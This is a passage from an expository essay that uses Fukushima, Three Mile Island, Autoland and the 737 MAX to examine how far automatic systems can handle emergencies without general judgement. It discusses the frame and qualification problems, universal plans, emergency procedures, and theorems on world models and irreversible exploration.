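Yoshida also had to keep water going into Unit 1. The fire engine was running out of fresh water, so he ordered a switch to seawater, according to TEPCO's own timeline. The explosion damaged the hoses, and injection only began at 19:04. Meanwhile, in Tokyo, Prime Minister Naoto Kan had asked whether seawater might restart the chain reaction. The head of the Nuclear Safety Commission told him there was little need to worry about that. (The committee called its account of this meeting provisional, because it had not yet interviewed Kan.)

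A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and learned that the injection had already started. He asked Yoshida to stop because the politicians were still discussing it. TEPCO's headquarters agreed that the injection could not continue without approval. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to ignore the order to stop that he was about to give. He then gave the order loudly enough for the whole room to hear. The seawater kept flowing, and Kan approved it soon afterwards.

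Yoshida's decision looks correct given what he knew at the time. He could not know how long a pause would last, and the fuel would get hotter the whole time. Obeying the order to pause would have avoided only a risk that the government's own adviser considered small. Salt water ruins a reactor, but this reactor had little value left to protect. Yoshida had misread Unit 1 for most of an evening, but he weighed its dangers well once he knew what they were.

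### How an automatic protection system works

The automatic systems at these plants used much less information than the people did. A typical reactor protection system works in five steps.

1. Several sensors measure the same quantity, such as pressure, temperature or water level.
2. Separate electronic channels compare each sensor's reading with a threshold that engineers fixed in advance. A channel that finds the reading beyond the threshold votes to act. Some thresholds include a delay. The condenser at Fukushima's Unit 1, for example, started only after the pressure had stayed at about 70 atmospheres or more for 15 seconds.
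3. A voting circuit counts the channels. In a common arrangement there are three, and the system acts if at least two of them agree.
4. The system carries out a fixed action. In many reactors this means cutting the current to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods, which absorb neutrons. The rods drop into the core and the chain reaction stops. A power cut has the same effect, so the rods don't need electricity to fall.
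5. Other fixed actions start the cooling pumps and close off the containment, each with its own sensors and thresholds.

Voting protects against both failing to act in a real emergency and acting when nothing is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real fault and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in some period, and that the channels fail independently.

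| Arrangement | Misses a real fault | Acts on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can act | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two channels, the designers can reduce one kind of mistake only by roughly doubling the other. Three channels make both about 33 times rarer. This figure comes from adding the probability that exactly two channels fail, 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, to the probability that all three fail, 0.01³.

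The calculation depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If one emergency in a thousand disables all three together, the chance of missing a real fault rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%. Most of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth or fifth channel would barely help. The tsunami was a shared cause because it flooded the generators and switchboards of several reactors at once.

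The system can carry out these steps without general judgement or an understanding of what an explosion is, because its designers gave it very few options, worked out the harms beforehand, and had a safe state to send the plant to. A safe state is a condition, such as shut down and cooled, that a system can be put into whenever something goes wrong. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to keep a plant within defined limits for pressures, temperatures and equipment settings. If the plant goes outside those limits, a second line of defence, ideally consisting of engineered equipment, should return it to a safe state.

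A safe state makes expected harms very easy to compare. Suppose the electricity lost by shutting down a healthy reactor counts as a harm of 1 and a missed accident as 10,000. Shutting down then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of a real fault is above one in 10,000. The machine doesn't need a precise estimate of that chance, since it should shut down whether the chance is 2% or 60%, and the designers can set the threshold cautiously.

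Venting is different because the right choice depends on a fairly good estimate of the danger and on what is happening outside the plant. In the invented figures used earlier, venting does 30 units of harm and an explosion does 1000. If venting is certain to prevent the explosion and the only alternative is to wait, the machine should vent when the chance of an explosion is above 3%. But if the town is full of people and venting would do 300 units of harm, the machine should vent only when the chance is above 30%.

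### The design basis and the operator's first half hour

Engineers can choose thresholds and actions in advance only for accidents they have thought about. The design basis is the set of accidents that a plant's designers analyse and build protection against. For each one, they calculate how fast the temperature and pressure would rise, how soon the equipment would have to act, and how much cooling water it would take.

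Nuclear engineers also avoid relying on operators at the start of such an accident. In Britain, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) tells inspectors to expect that, for about 30 minutes after the plant alerts the operators, no human action will be needed to keep it safe. The automatic equipment must be able to manage alone for that long, which requires, for example, enough cooling water. The Western European regulators' association uses the same figure but counts from when the fault occurs. As examples of the minimum delay a cautious safety analysis might assume, the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes before actions in the control room and 60 before actions elsewhere in the plant.

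ONR uses the half hour because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms before they understand what has happened. It describes the half hour as a design principle, meant to make engineers build equipment that does not depend on a quick human response. It does not claim to have measured how long a person needs.

Operators may still start a safety system before it starts automatically, and they may step in if it fails. But they should not be able to switch off or turn down a system that is working correctly while the protection signal is still active. At Three Mile Island, Frederick turned down the injection less than five minutes into the accident, which he should not have been able to do in a plant that met this British standard.

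ONR also allows exceptions where the human decision is simple. A crane driver who hears an alarm only has to stop the crane, which is always the right response, so the safety analysis may assume a faster reaction. Owners of plants with simpler systems than a power reactor's may argue that the half hour has little value. At T2 Laboratories, the reactor exploded about ten minutes after the first report of trouble, so people at a chemical plant can have less than half an hour to work out what is wrong.

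The 30-minute expectation applies only to accidents within the design basis. For more severe accidents, ONR tells inspectors to be considerably cautious about any claim that operators will act early, because operators' only experience of such events comes from exercises and limited simulators. Fukushima's designers had allowed for waves of only about three metres, and TEPCO's later reassessments had raised the figure to about six. After the tsunami hit, people at the plant had to act almost immediately, with no instructions for the situation they were in.

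### An automatic landing

An aircraft can't stop in the air when something goes wrong. The closest it has to a safe state is being parked on a runway with the engines off, which may be 20 minutes away. Garmin's Autoland is designed to land the aircraft if the pilot can't. It picks an airport, flies there, announces itself by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

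Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). A twin-engine King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed the plane there safely.

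Early accounts of the Autoland landing suggested that people were less involved than they were. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*, reported a Federal Aviation Administration statement that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system had been activated. Autoland also broadcast "pilot incapacitation" by radio. But the operating company told AIN that both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave the system on. They were in cloud and ice over mountains, didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, and could choose only between full automation and none. They watched the system throughout and were ready to take over.

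The landing therefore took place under human supervision, and the pilots chose to trust Autoland enough to leave it engaged. The tower controller also helped by keeping other aircraft away. Even so, according to the company, the machine chose the airport and flew the approach and landing in a real emergency. Autoland was wrong about the pilots' condition, but it did not need to detect whether they were conscious, because landing at a suitable airport was a good response either way.

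### One bad sensor

The opposite happened on Boeing's 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push it back down. MCAS acted when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

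In October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots brought it back up, but MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds after they let go of the switch. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading of nearly 75 degrees set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

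MCAS did what its designers had programmed it to do. Pushing the nose down would have been the right response if the sensor reading had been true, but it was dangerous when the reading was false, and the system had no second channel to check the reading against. The same design fault would have done much less harm in a reactor, where a shutdown caused by one faulty sensor loses some electricity.

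Boeing fixed this without giving the software general judgement. The revised version compares the two sensors and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. With only two sensors it can't identify the faulty one, but it doesn't need to, because the pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. Being off is therefore a safe state for MCAS, even though the aircraft as a whole has no safe state in flight.

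A person with general knowledge could have noticed the problem another way, by realizing that an airliner climbing steadily after take-off cannot be meeting the air at 75 degrees. Engineers can program that check too, if they think of it before the accident.

### Where automatic protection stops being enough

Premise 5 of the argument from the reactor case, that choosing well takes wide knowledge and judgement, is not true of every emergency. The protection system at Three Mile Island stopped the chain reaction in eight seconds and started emergency injection within about two minutes. Nobody approved either action, and both were correct. The core would have stayed intact if the people present had interfered less.

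A defender of the argument might reply, correctly, that the system only carried out its designers' judgement. But the argument is about what the machine itself must have, and design done years earlier does not count as human input. The reply is better taken as a point about when to weigh the harms. Somebody has to weigh them, and engineers at their desks can often do it more carefully than a machine or an operator can during an emergency.

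These accidents are not a fair sample for comparing how often people and machines make mistakes, because inquiries investigate disasters, while an automatic shutdown that works may only lose a day's electricity production and attract little attention. But automatic protection is a good counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim about all emergencies.

The counterexample holds only while the plant is in a condition its designers planned for. The valves on Fukushima's condenser closed because their control circuit was built to shut them if a pipe broke, and losing power had the same effect on the circuit as a broken pipe. Closing them is sensible when a pipe is leaking radioactive steam. At Fukushima the circuit worked as designed but made the accident worse, because closing the valves removed one of the few remaining ways to get rid of heat after the plant had lost power and most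 of its cooling.

The available options can also change during an accident. After the tsunami, Yoshida's staff read gauges with bus batteries, pumped seawater with fire engines and opened a valve with a borrowed compressor. Nobody had connected any of these to the protection system, so it could not have selected them through a threshold or vote. Finding them took people who knew that equipment such as a fire engine had other uses.

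A safe state may be hard to maintain, or may not exist. Control rods stop a nuclear chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel still needs cooling long afterwards. In a chemical plant with no inhibitor left and a full quench tank, opening the vent may be the machine's only option, and whether to do so depends partly on whether the residents downwind have left. At Fukushima, people misjudged whether residents had left even though they could telephone the town office.

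## Whether the dangers can be listed in advance

Automatic protection works best against accidents its designers have foreseen. Premise 4 of the argument from the reactor case is that designers cannot foresee everything, because no list made in advance covers all the dangerous ways of reaching a goal. If the premise is false, engineers could in principle extend automatic protection to every emergency, and the machine would never need its own judgement.

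### The conditions for one action

It is hard to list even the conditions under which a single action works. In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. However many conditions a rule includes, someone can think of another, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

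A machine would never inject the inhibitor if it first had to confirm every condition that injecting it depends on. Among other things, injecting it works only if the tank contains inhibitor, the pump has power, the pipe is clear and the stirrer is running. The supplier must also have delivered the right chemical, cold weather must not have thickened it, and the valves must not still be shut from last week's maintenance.

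People don't confirm every condition either. McCarthy imagines giving someone the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The person suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge. When told the solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Most people ignore these possibilities without having disproved them.

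McCarthy proposed a formal rule, circumscription, that lets a machine do the same. Suppose the machine knows that injection works unless something prevents it. It then assumes that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. Let *P*(*x*) mean "*x* prevents the injection", and let *A*(*P*) be the known facts about *P*. For any condition Φ, circumscription allows this step:

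[*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*))] → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

In words, if Φ fits the known facts and everything that satisfies Φ is an obstacle, then nothing else is an obstacle. If the only known obstacle is the stopped stirrer, Φ can be "is the stopped stirrer", and the machine concludes that the stirrer is the only obstacle. When a sensor later reports a blocked pipe, the machine withdraws that conclusion. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

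The method is risky when harms are very unequal, because it assumes that an unmentioned danger is absent, whether that danger would spoil a batch or kill a hundred people. In the invented figures above, a machine that assumed the injection would work would ignore 15 of the 16.94 units of expected harm. McCarthy wrote that one can treat the method's conclusion as settled in a puzzle, but that beside a real river it is only a hypothesis, and a cautious program could look for more facts before acting on it.

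Calculating expected harm doesn't remove the difficulty, because a table of expected harms contains only the outcomes that somebody thought to include. McCarthy similarly pointed out that people picture the normal situation before they think of sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely one is.

### Three robots and a bomb

The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant without examining all of them. *Cognitive Wheels*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, introduces the problem with a story about three robots.

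The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. But the bomb is on the wagon too, and it explodes. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along. A machine in the reactor case could make the same mistake. It might know that the vent releases poisonous vapour and that the wind is blowing towards the town, but open the vent without combining the two facts.

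The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. A vessel might likewise burst while a plant machine built this way is still calculating how venting affects the water bill.

The third robot, R2D1, can label consequences as relevant or irrelevant and is told to ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of them to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes. At the plant, it would list irrelevant consequences such as the inhibitor having no effect on the canteen fridge. The labels save R2D1 no time because it has to examine each consequence before it can ignore it.

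A faster computer helps less than one might expect, because the important consequence may depend on two facts together, as it did with the wagon and the bomb. A machine that took a thousandth of a second to check each consequence could check 600,000 in ten minutes, about as long as the people at T2 Laboratories had, but 1,100 facts already form more pairs than that.

Dennett argues that more knowledge wouldn't solve the problem either. Even if R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect it could detect, it would still have to find the 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon among facts such as the 0.999996 probability that the room will contain no live elephants. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", he writes, unless its design lets it find the right knowledge at the right time. If he is right, the wide factual knowledge in premise 5 is not enough by itself.

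The name "frame problem" originally referred to a narrower difficulty with early planning programs, which described the world in logical sentences. For each action, they needed further sentences, called frame axioms, stating what the action left unchanged. With 50 actions and 200 properties that might change, a program could need 10,000 frame axioms. Programmers tried assuming that nothing changes unless an action's definition includes the change, but this leads to R1's mistake. If the definition of carrying a plate doesn't include moving the food on it, the program will predict that the turkey stays in the kitchen.

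McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, thought non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved this narrow problem. He wanted a different name for the broader one and liked "prediction problem", a term the AI researcher Drew McDermott used. The broader problem is what matters at the reactor, because the machine must notice the town and ignore the fridge.

People have the problem too, and Dennett doubts that they avoid trouble mainly by planning well. They remember stories about other people's mistakes and check their progress as they go. A machine could check its progress too, by injecting a little inhibitor and watching the temperature before deciding whether to add more. It could not test flooding or venting as safely, because an explosion is an irreversible mistake and the machine could not learn by trial and error.

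### A response for every situation

Designers could choose every response beforehand so that the machine would not need to do this reasoning. Marcel Schoppers proposed this and called the complete set of responses a universal plan.

Ginsberg objects that a table of responses grows exponentially, because *n* on/off sensors give 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible situations. Fifty sensors give about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> situations. A computer that filled in a million entries a second would need about 36 years to finish the table.

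A circuit might store the same plan more compactly, so Ginsberg counted circuits as well. With *n* sensors and *a* on/off outputs, there are (2<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> plans. There are at most 16<sup>*g*</sup>(*g* + *n*)<sup>2*g*+*a*</sup> circuits of *g* gates, because each gate is one of 16 types and each of the 2*g* + *a* connections can come from any gate or sensor. There are enough circuits for all the plans only if *g* grows roughly as fast as 2<sup>*n*</sup>. By this formula, with 50 sensors and a single output that says only whether to act, almost every plan needs more than ten trillion gates.

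Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that this is true of arbitrary plans, most of which have no pattern. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, which can make the necessary circuit exponentially smaller.

To support this, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks. Ginsberg had offered the task of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" as too hard for a universal plan. Chapman showed Blockhead working with 45 blocks, which have about 10<sup>56</sup> possible arrangements. It acts correctly in all of them, using a decision circuit of 152 gates.

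Blockhead does this by tracking only a few points in the scene. It finds the bottom block of the stack it is copying and looks for another block with the same letter. It moves anything on top of that block onto the table, puts the block in place and goes up to the next letter. It never represents the other blocks, so their arrangement makes no difference. The gate count slightly understates what the task requires, because a separate visual system finds the blocks, and Chapman let that system read their positions directly from the simulation.

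Chapman's reply answers the objection about the number of possible situations, because a plant with 50 sensors may need only a few different responses. But Blockhead can ignore which blocks it moves onto the table only because no block does any harm there. If one of them were R1's bomb, the program would need to know which. A reactor's designers can leave out a distinction only after establishing that it doesn't affect the harm, and they may be mistaken. Chapman accepted that Pengi, his earlier program for playing a video game, could not recognize some kinds of new situation.

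Despite his count, Ginsberg said he would not argue against planning for every reasonably likely contingency, or even every vaguely likely one. He was concerned about the rest. For example, someone stacking blocks while a baby keeps moving them might eventually lock the baby in the bathroom, and whether that is sensible depends partly on whose baby it is. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from stored plans that cover only some. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) had defended storing more responses as a way to use extra memory to save time.

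That exchange of memory for time is hard to avoid. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, universal plans cannot in general be small and fast and also certain to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. A machine can instead use a huge table that it searches quickly, or a compact but slow planner that works out the next step afresh each time. The proof covers planning problems in general, and the problem at a particular plant may be much easier.

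### Procedures after Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty when writing instructions for people. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators had to diagnose what had gone wrong to find the right procedure. The nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum adds in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (2016) that even a correct diagnosis didn't help much if the equipment named in the procedure was unavailable or faulty.

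Older emergency procedures for nuclear plants mostly covered single faults, such as one broken pipe. According to the IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985), experience and simulator tests showed that operators also needed help with combinations of faults, unusual starting conditions and unexpected responses from people or equipment. Writing a procedure for each combination soon becomes impractical, because a plant with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

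Engineers avoided this growth by noticing that operators can usually decide what to do next without knowing how the plant reached its present condition. The IAEA describes three approaches based on this idea, alongside the older event-based one. The right-hand column below applies each to the chemical reactor.

| Approach | What the operators must establish | In the reactor case |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Which fault started the emergency | The cooling pump failed, so start the spare |
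| Symptom | Which readings are outside their limits | The temperature is too high, so lower it |
| Function | Which safety function is failing | Heat removal is failing, so restore or replace it |
| State | What overall condition the plant is in | The vessel is hot, stirred and still at low pressure, so inject the inhibitor |

The IAEA notes that the number of states is finite if one counts only those that require different actions. That number can be small, because thousands of different accidents may all require the operators to restore cooling, although a finite number can also be enormous, as 2<sup>50</sup> is. Chapman meant this kind of structure. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for a list of accidents but much less so for a list of the functions a plant must protect.

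One disadvantage of the shorter list is that a procedure for a safety function may only stop things from getting worse, whereas one for a particular event can give the best response to it. The IAEA therefore recommended combining the two kinds of procedure, although they may then give contradictory instructions. In one country, operators followed the event procedures while a technical adviser monitored the state of the whole plant and could order them to switch.

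Symptoms can also mislead. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* raises the concern that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, leaving operators with an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. At Three Mile Island, for example, the rising water level could have meant either too much water or boiling. An instruction to restore cooling is also little use if no working equipment can do it.

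For accidents that damage the core, nuclear plants have severe-accident management guidelines, which leave more to the judgment of emergency staff. The guidelines list possible strategies, such as adding water or venting the containment, with the drawbacks of each. Staff then weigh the strategies in the circumstances.

Such guidelines can evidently list many of the dangers in advance. They leave open how the dangers compare on the day, which depends on things like the wind, the remaining water and the number of people still in the town. This doesn't show that a rule for the comparison is impossible, since a regulator might leave the comparison to people for the sake of accountability.

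### What learned models change

All these methods depend on rules that someone wrote down. The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, explains why adding rules about relevance doesn't solve the frame problem. The machine needs some way to decide which of those rules apply, which seems to take further rules, and so on without end. Retrieving each fact and then checking whether it is relevant doesn't work either, because that is how R2D1 failed.

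Training a neural network adjusts numerical weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The network has no list of relevance rules to search. Given a description of the plant that mentions a chemical known to react with water, a language model may produce a warning against flooding even though nobody wrote a rule connecting the two.

Language models also come closer to something McCarthy wanted. In his 1985 notes, he distinguished redesigning a robot from telling it a relevant fact, which someone can do without understanding how the robot works. He complained that programs of the time could start drawing false conclusions when people gave them more true facts. No engineer has to rewrite a language model before it can take in a plain-English maintenance note saying that the quench tank is full, though the model may still fail to use the note.

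Whether this solves the frame problem or hides it depends partly on what the solution is for. Dennett wanted to know how thinking is possible, and he used the term "cognitive wheel" for a design that may work brilliantly but has no counterpart in biology. A neural network that picked out the right facts could still be a cognitive wheel and leave his question unanswered. A plant owner doesn't need that answer, but does need to know when the network will miss something. This is harder to discover from billions of weights than from a written list, where an inspector can see that nobody included the wind.

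The sceptical case is stronger for unfamiliar situations. Wheeler distinguishes acting sensibly within a given context from adapting to new contexts when nobody can say how many there might be. He reports the view that most AI researchers, including those who used neural networks, had avoided the frame problem by working in small artificial worlds where designers could identify every context beforehand. This criticism applies less well to language models, because their training text covers a far wider range of situations. But training still relies on the past. Dennett described designs built on stereotyped situations as a bet on which patterns will recur, and training a network is a similar bet on many more patterns.

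The bet can at least be tested. Dennett observes that people judge an agent's intelligence partly by asking what it would have done if the facts had been different, for example if someone had told it that the turkey was poisoned. A tester could hide one sentence in a long maintenance log, saying a school is holding its sports day downwind, and see whether the machine still opens the vent. The tester could then replace that sentence with fifty irrelevant ones and check that they don't change the machine's choice. Passing many such tests is some evidence that a machine can find what matters, but testers can only vary the facts that occur to them.

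## How much knowledge of the world the choice requires

The first part of premise 5 is that choosing well takes wide factual knowledge. For example, a machine can see why a school's sports day matters only if it knows that vapour drifts with the wind and that children breathe it in.

In the invented figures used earlier, injecting the inhibitor had the lowest expected harm, at 16.94, and venting came next at 30. Each row of the table below adds one fact to those figures, and that fact alone changes which option is best.

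| Field | Added fact | Effect on expected harm | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | The contents don't react with water | Flooding falls to 1 | Flood |
| Plant condition | The stirrer has stopped, so the inhibitor fails half the time | Injecting rises to 251 | Vent |
| Weather | The wind is blowing out to sea | Venting falls to 3 | Vent |
| Where people are | Contractors are inside the reactor building, so a runaway does 2,000 units of harm instead of 500 | Injecting rises to 61.94 | Vent |
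| Medicine | The local hospital has a treatment that halves the harm of the vapour | Venting falls to 15 | Vent |

A machine could still be correct in prospect if it had no way of learning one of these facts. This exception doesn't apply to a machine that has a working wind gauge but doesn't know that vapour travels with the wind.

The knowledge has to be broad, but much of it can be shallow. Venting is a better choice than injecting whether venting does 3 units of harm or 15, so the machine doesn't need to know the exact figure. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, observes that people plan with compact mental models that leave out whatever is irrelevant to the task, and lose little by doing so.

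### Machines that cope with changes

A world model is an internal representation that predicts the results of actions, including actions never tried. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among its uses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that machines could do without such models, because the world is its own best model and a machine can keep looking at it.

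Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind are evidence against his view, at least for machines with wide abilities. The first, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns causal models. A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It can be used to predict what happens when somebody changes something, which a record of correlations can't. For example, the alarm light in a plant comes on when a vessel's temperature is high, but unplugging the light won't cool the vessel.

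Richens and Everitt studied a machine that learns how someone has changed its surroundings, for example by stopping the stirrer, and has to choose without any practice in the new conditions. Its regret is the gap between the expected result of its choice and that of the best choice. They proved that if the machine never has any regret after such changes or random mixtures of them, the causal model of everything that influences the result can be worked out from its choices. This holds for almost all decision problems, and the exceptions are finely balanced ones. If the regret is small, the recovered model is slightly wrong, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret. They also proved the converse, that a machine with a good enough causal model can choose well after such changes.

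The proof works by finding the point at which the machine switches from one option to the other. Suppose a tester knows how much harm each outcome does but not the probability *p* that the contents are badly mixed when the stirrer is off. Venting does 30 units of harm. Injecting does 2 if the contents are well mixed and 500 if they aren't. The tester tells the machine that someone stopped the stirrer with probability *q*, and otherwise made sure that the contents were well mixed.

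When *q* is 0, the machine injects. As the tester raises *q*, the machine eventually switches to venting, and at that point the two options have equal expected harm:

2 + 498*pq* = 30

If the switch comes at *q* = 0.112, then *p* is about 0.5. The tester has worked out how the stirrer affects the mixing only by watching whether the machine vents or injects. Repeating the test with the stirrer forced to run gives a second probability, and if the two differ, the stirrer must influence the mixing.

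Richens and Everitt apply the result to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. She can't experiment by making random decisions. To judge these patients' risks well, she has to know roughly how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI that did equally well there would need similar knowledge.

The theorem requires the machine to cope with changes to every variable that affects the result. A machine that copes with fewer changes may need a less complete model. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the relevant surroundings, such as a diagnosis. It doesn't cover cooling a reactor, which changes the reactor, but the example above avoids this problem by treating the mixing as settled before the machine acts. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, and a later paper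 cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims that it holds "even under mediation", meaning for decisions that do affect the surroundings.

### Machines that achieve many goals

The second theorem deals with actions that change the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a machine that receives goals of up to *n* steps, such as opening a valve and later bringing the vessel below 80 °C. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They proved that the machine's choices then determine the probability *P* of each result of each action, with an error of at most

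√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the machine faces a series of bets. Suppose a valve sticks with some unknown probability. For each number *r*, the machine bets that the valve will stick either at most *r* times in 100 operations or more than *r* times. Its first action reveals its choice. A competent machine bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is small and on "at most *r*" when *r* is large. If it switches at about *r* = 30, the valve sticks about 30% of the time.

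Richens and colleagues tested a version of this in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their machine failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but they still recovered a model with a low average error. The error shrank as the machine could handle longer goals.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If the inhibitor has a 3% chance of failing and a machine achieves 101-step goals at 90% of the best possible success rate, the formula allows an error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the recovered estimate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.5%. Guaranteeing an error below 0.3 points would require the machine to do as well on goals of about 7,200 steps. Richens and colleagues accept that a machine can satisfy their conditions without learning some improbable results. In the reactor case, such results account for most of the harm.

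Richens and colleagues also proved that a machine needs no model of the world if it only has to get the right result from its very next action. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. A reactor trip system, for example, has a task this narrow. Richens and colleagues also point out that the "model" in an older theorem by Conant and Ashby can be a rule that takes the same action in every state, although the theorem is often cited as proof that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

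The two DeepMind theorems show that a machine needs a broad model of the world to handle a wide range of situations, so how much a reactor machine has to know depends on how many different emergencies it must handle. Neither theorem shows that a machine can acquire this knowledge, or that one machine must know everything. If the stirrer, the wind and the contractors may all differ from one emergency to the next, the first theorem is more relevant. Coping with such changes can also take more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged plant. For example, a machine can plan without knowing whether temperature drives pressure or the reverse as long as the two always rise together, but not once a leak makes them change separately.

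The second theorem also assumes that the machine observes everything relevant and that it can get from any state to any other, which implies that a plant can always recover from an explosion. No real plant satisfies either assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove the assumption about observation.

### Why the machine cannot learn by trying

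A machine could learn what flooding does by flooding the vessel. Theories of trial-and-error learning often assume, as Richens and colleagues do, that the learner can undo any mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without that assumption.

Cohen and colleagues studied machines that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. Such a machine eventually does as well as anything could from its current position, in any world that a computer could simulate. Even a machine in a ruined plant can meet this standard, because nothing could do better there. They proved that, in the long run, an asymptotically optimal machine is certain to be either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself, which for a capable machine would be a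 severe loss of abilities. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-perfect rewards forever.

Suppose the machine gives up flooding after ten tries. What it has seen so far is consistent with a possible world in which an eleventh flood would bring perfect rewards for ever. In that world the machine would keep falling short of the best it could do, so to meet the guarantee it must flood again, and must keep trying every other course of action too. If each flood has a separate 5% chance of destroying the plant, the plant has about a 49% chance of surviving 14 floods and under a 1% chance of surviving 90.

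A machine can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a machine chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B may never give a reward, or it may give none until some unknown moment and a reward of 1 from then on. The machine starts with a 50% belief that B will never give a reward and a 25% belief that it already does. It values the reward at each step 10% less than the reward at the step before.

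If the machine only presses A, it gets an average of 0.5. If it tries B once and returns to A when nothing comes, it expects 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, so it should try B. But if it presses B at step 100 and gets nothing, it is then about 99% sure that B will never pay. Another try is worth at most 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 it gets from A, so it should stick to A, even though B might start paying tomorrow.

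The only harm from pressing button B is a little lost time. If pressing it also had more than about a 15% chance of destroying the machine and ending all payment, even the first try would be a mistake. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

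The theorem concerns unlimited time and machines that can't rule out any computable world beforehand, so it doesn't mean that a machine in charge of a plant will blow it up. A machine that already knows some chemistry can rule out the world in which the eleventh flood brings perfect rewards, but it has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the plant.

### Simulators, accident records and text

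Chemists can test a few grams of the contents in a laboratory, and developers can use a simulator for a whole plant. Cohen and colleagues list simulation, which developers of self-driving cars use, as one approach to safe exploration.

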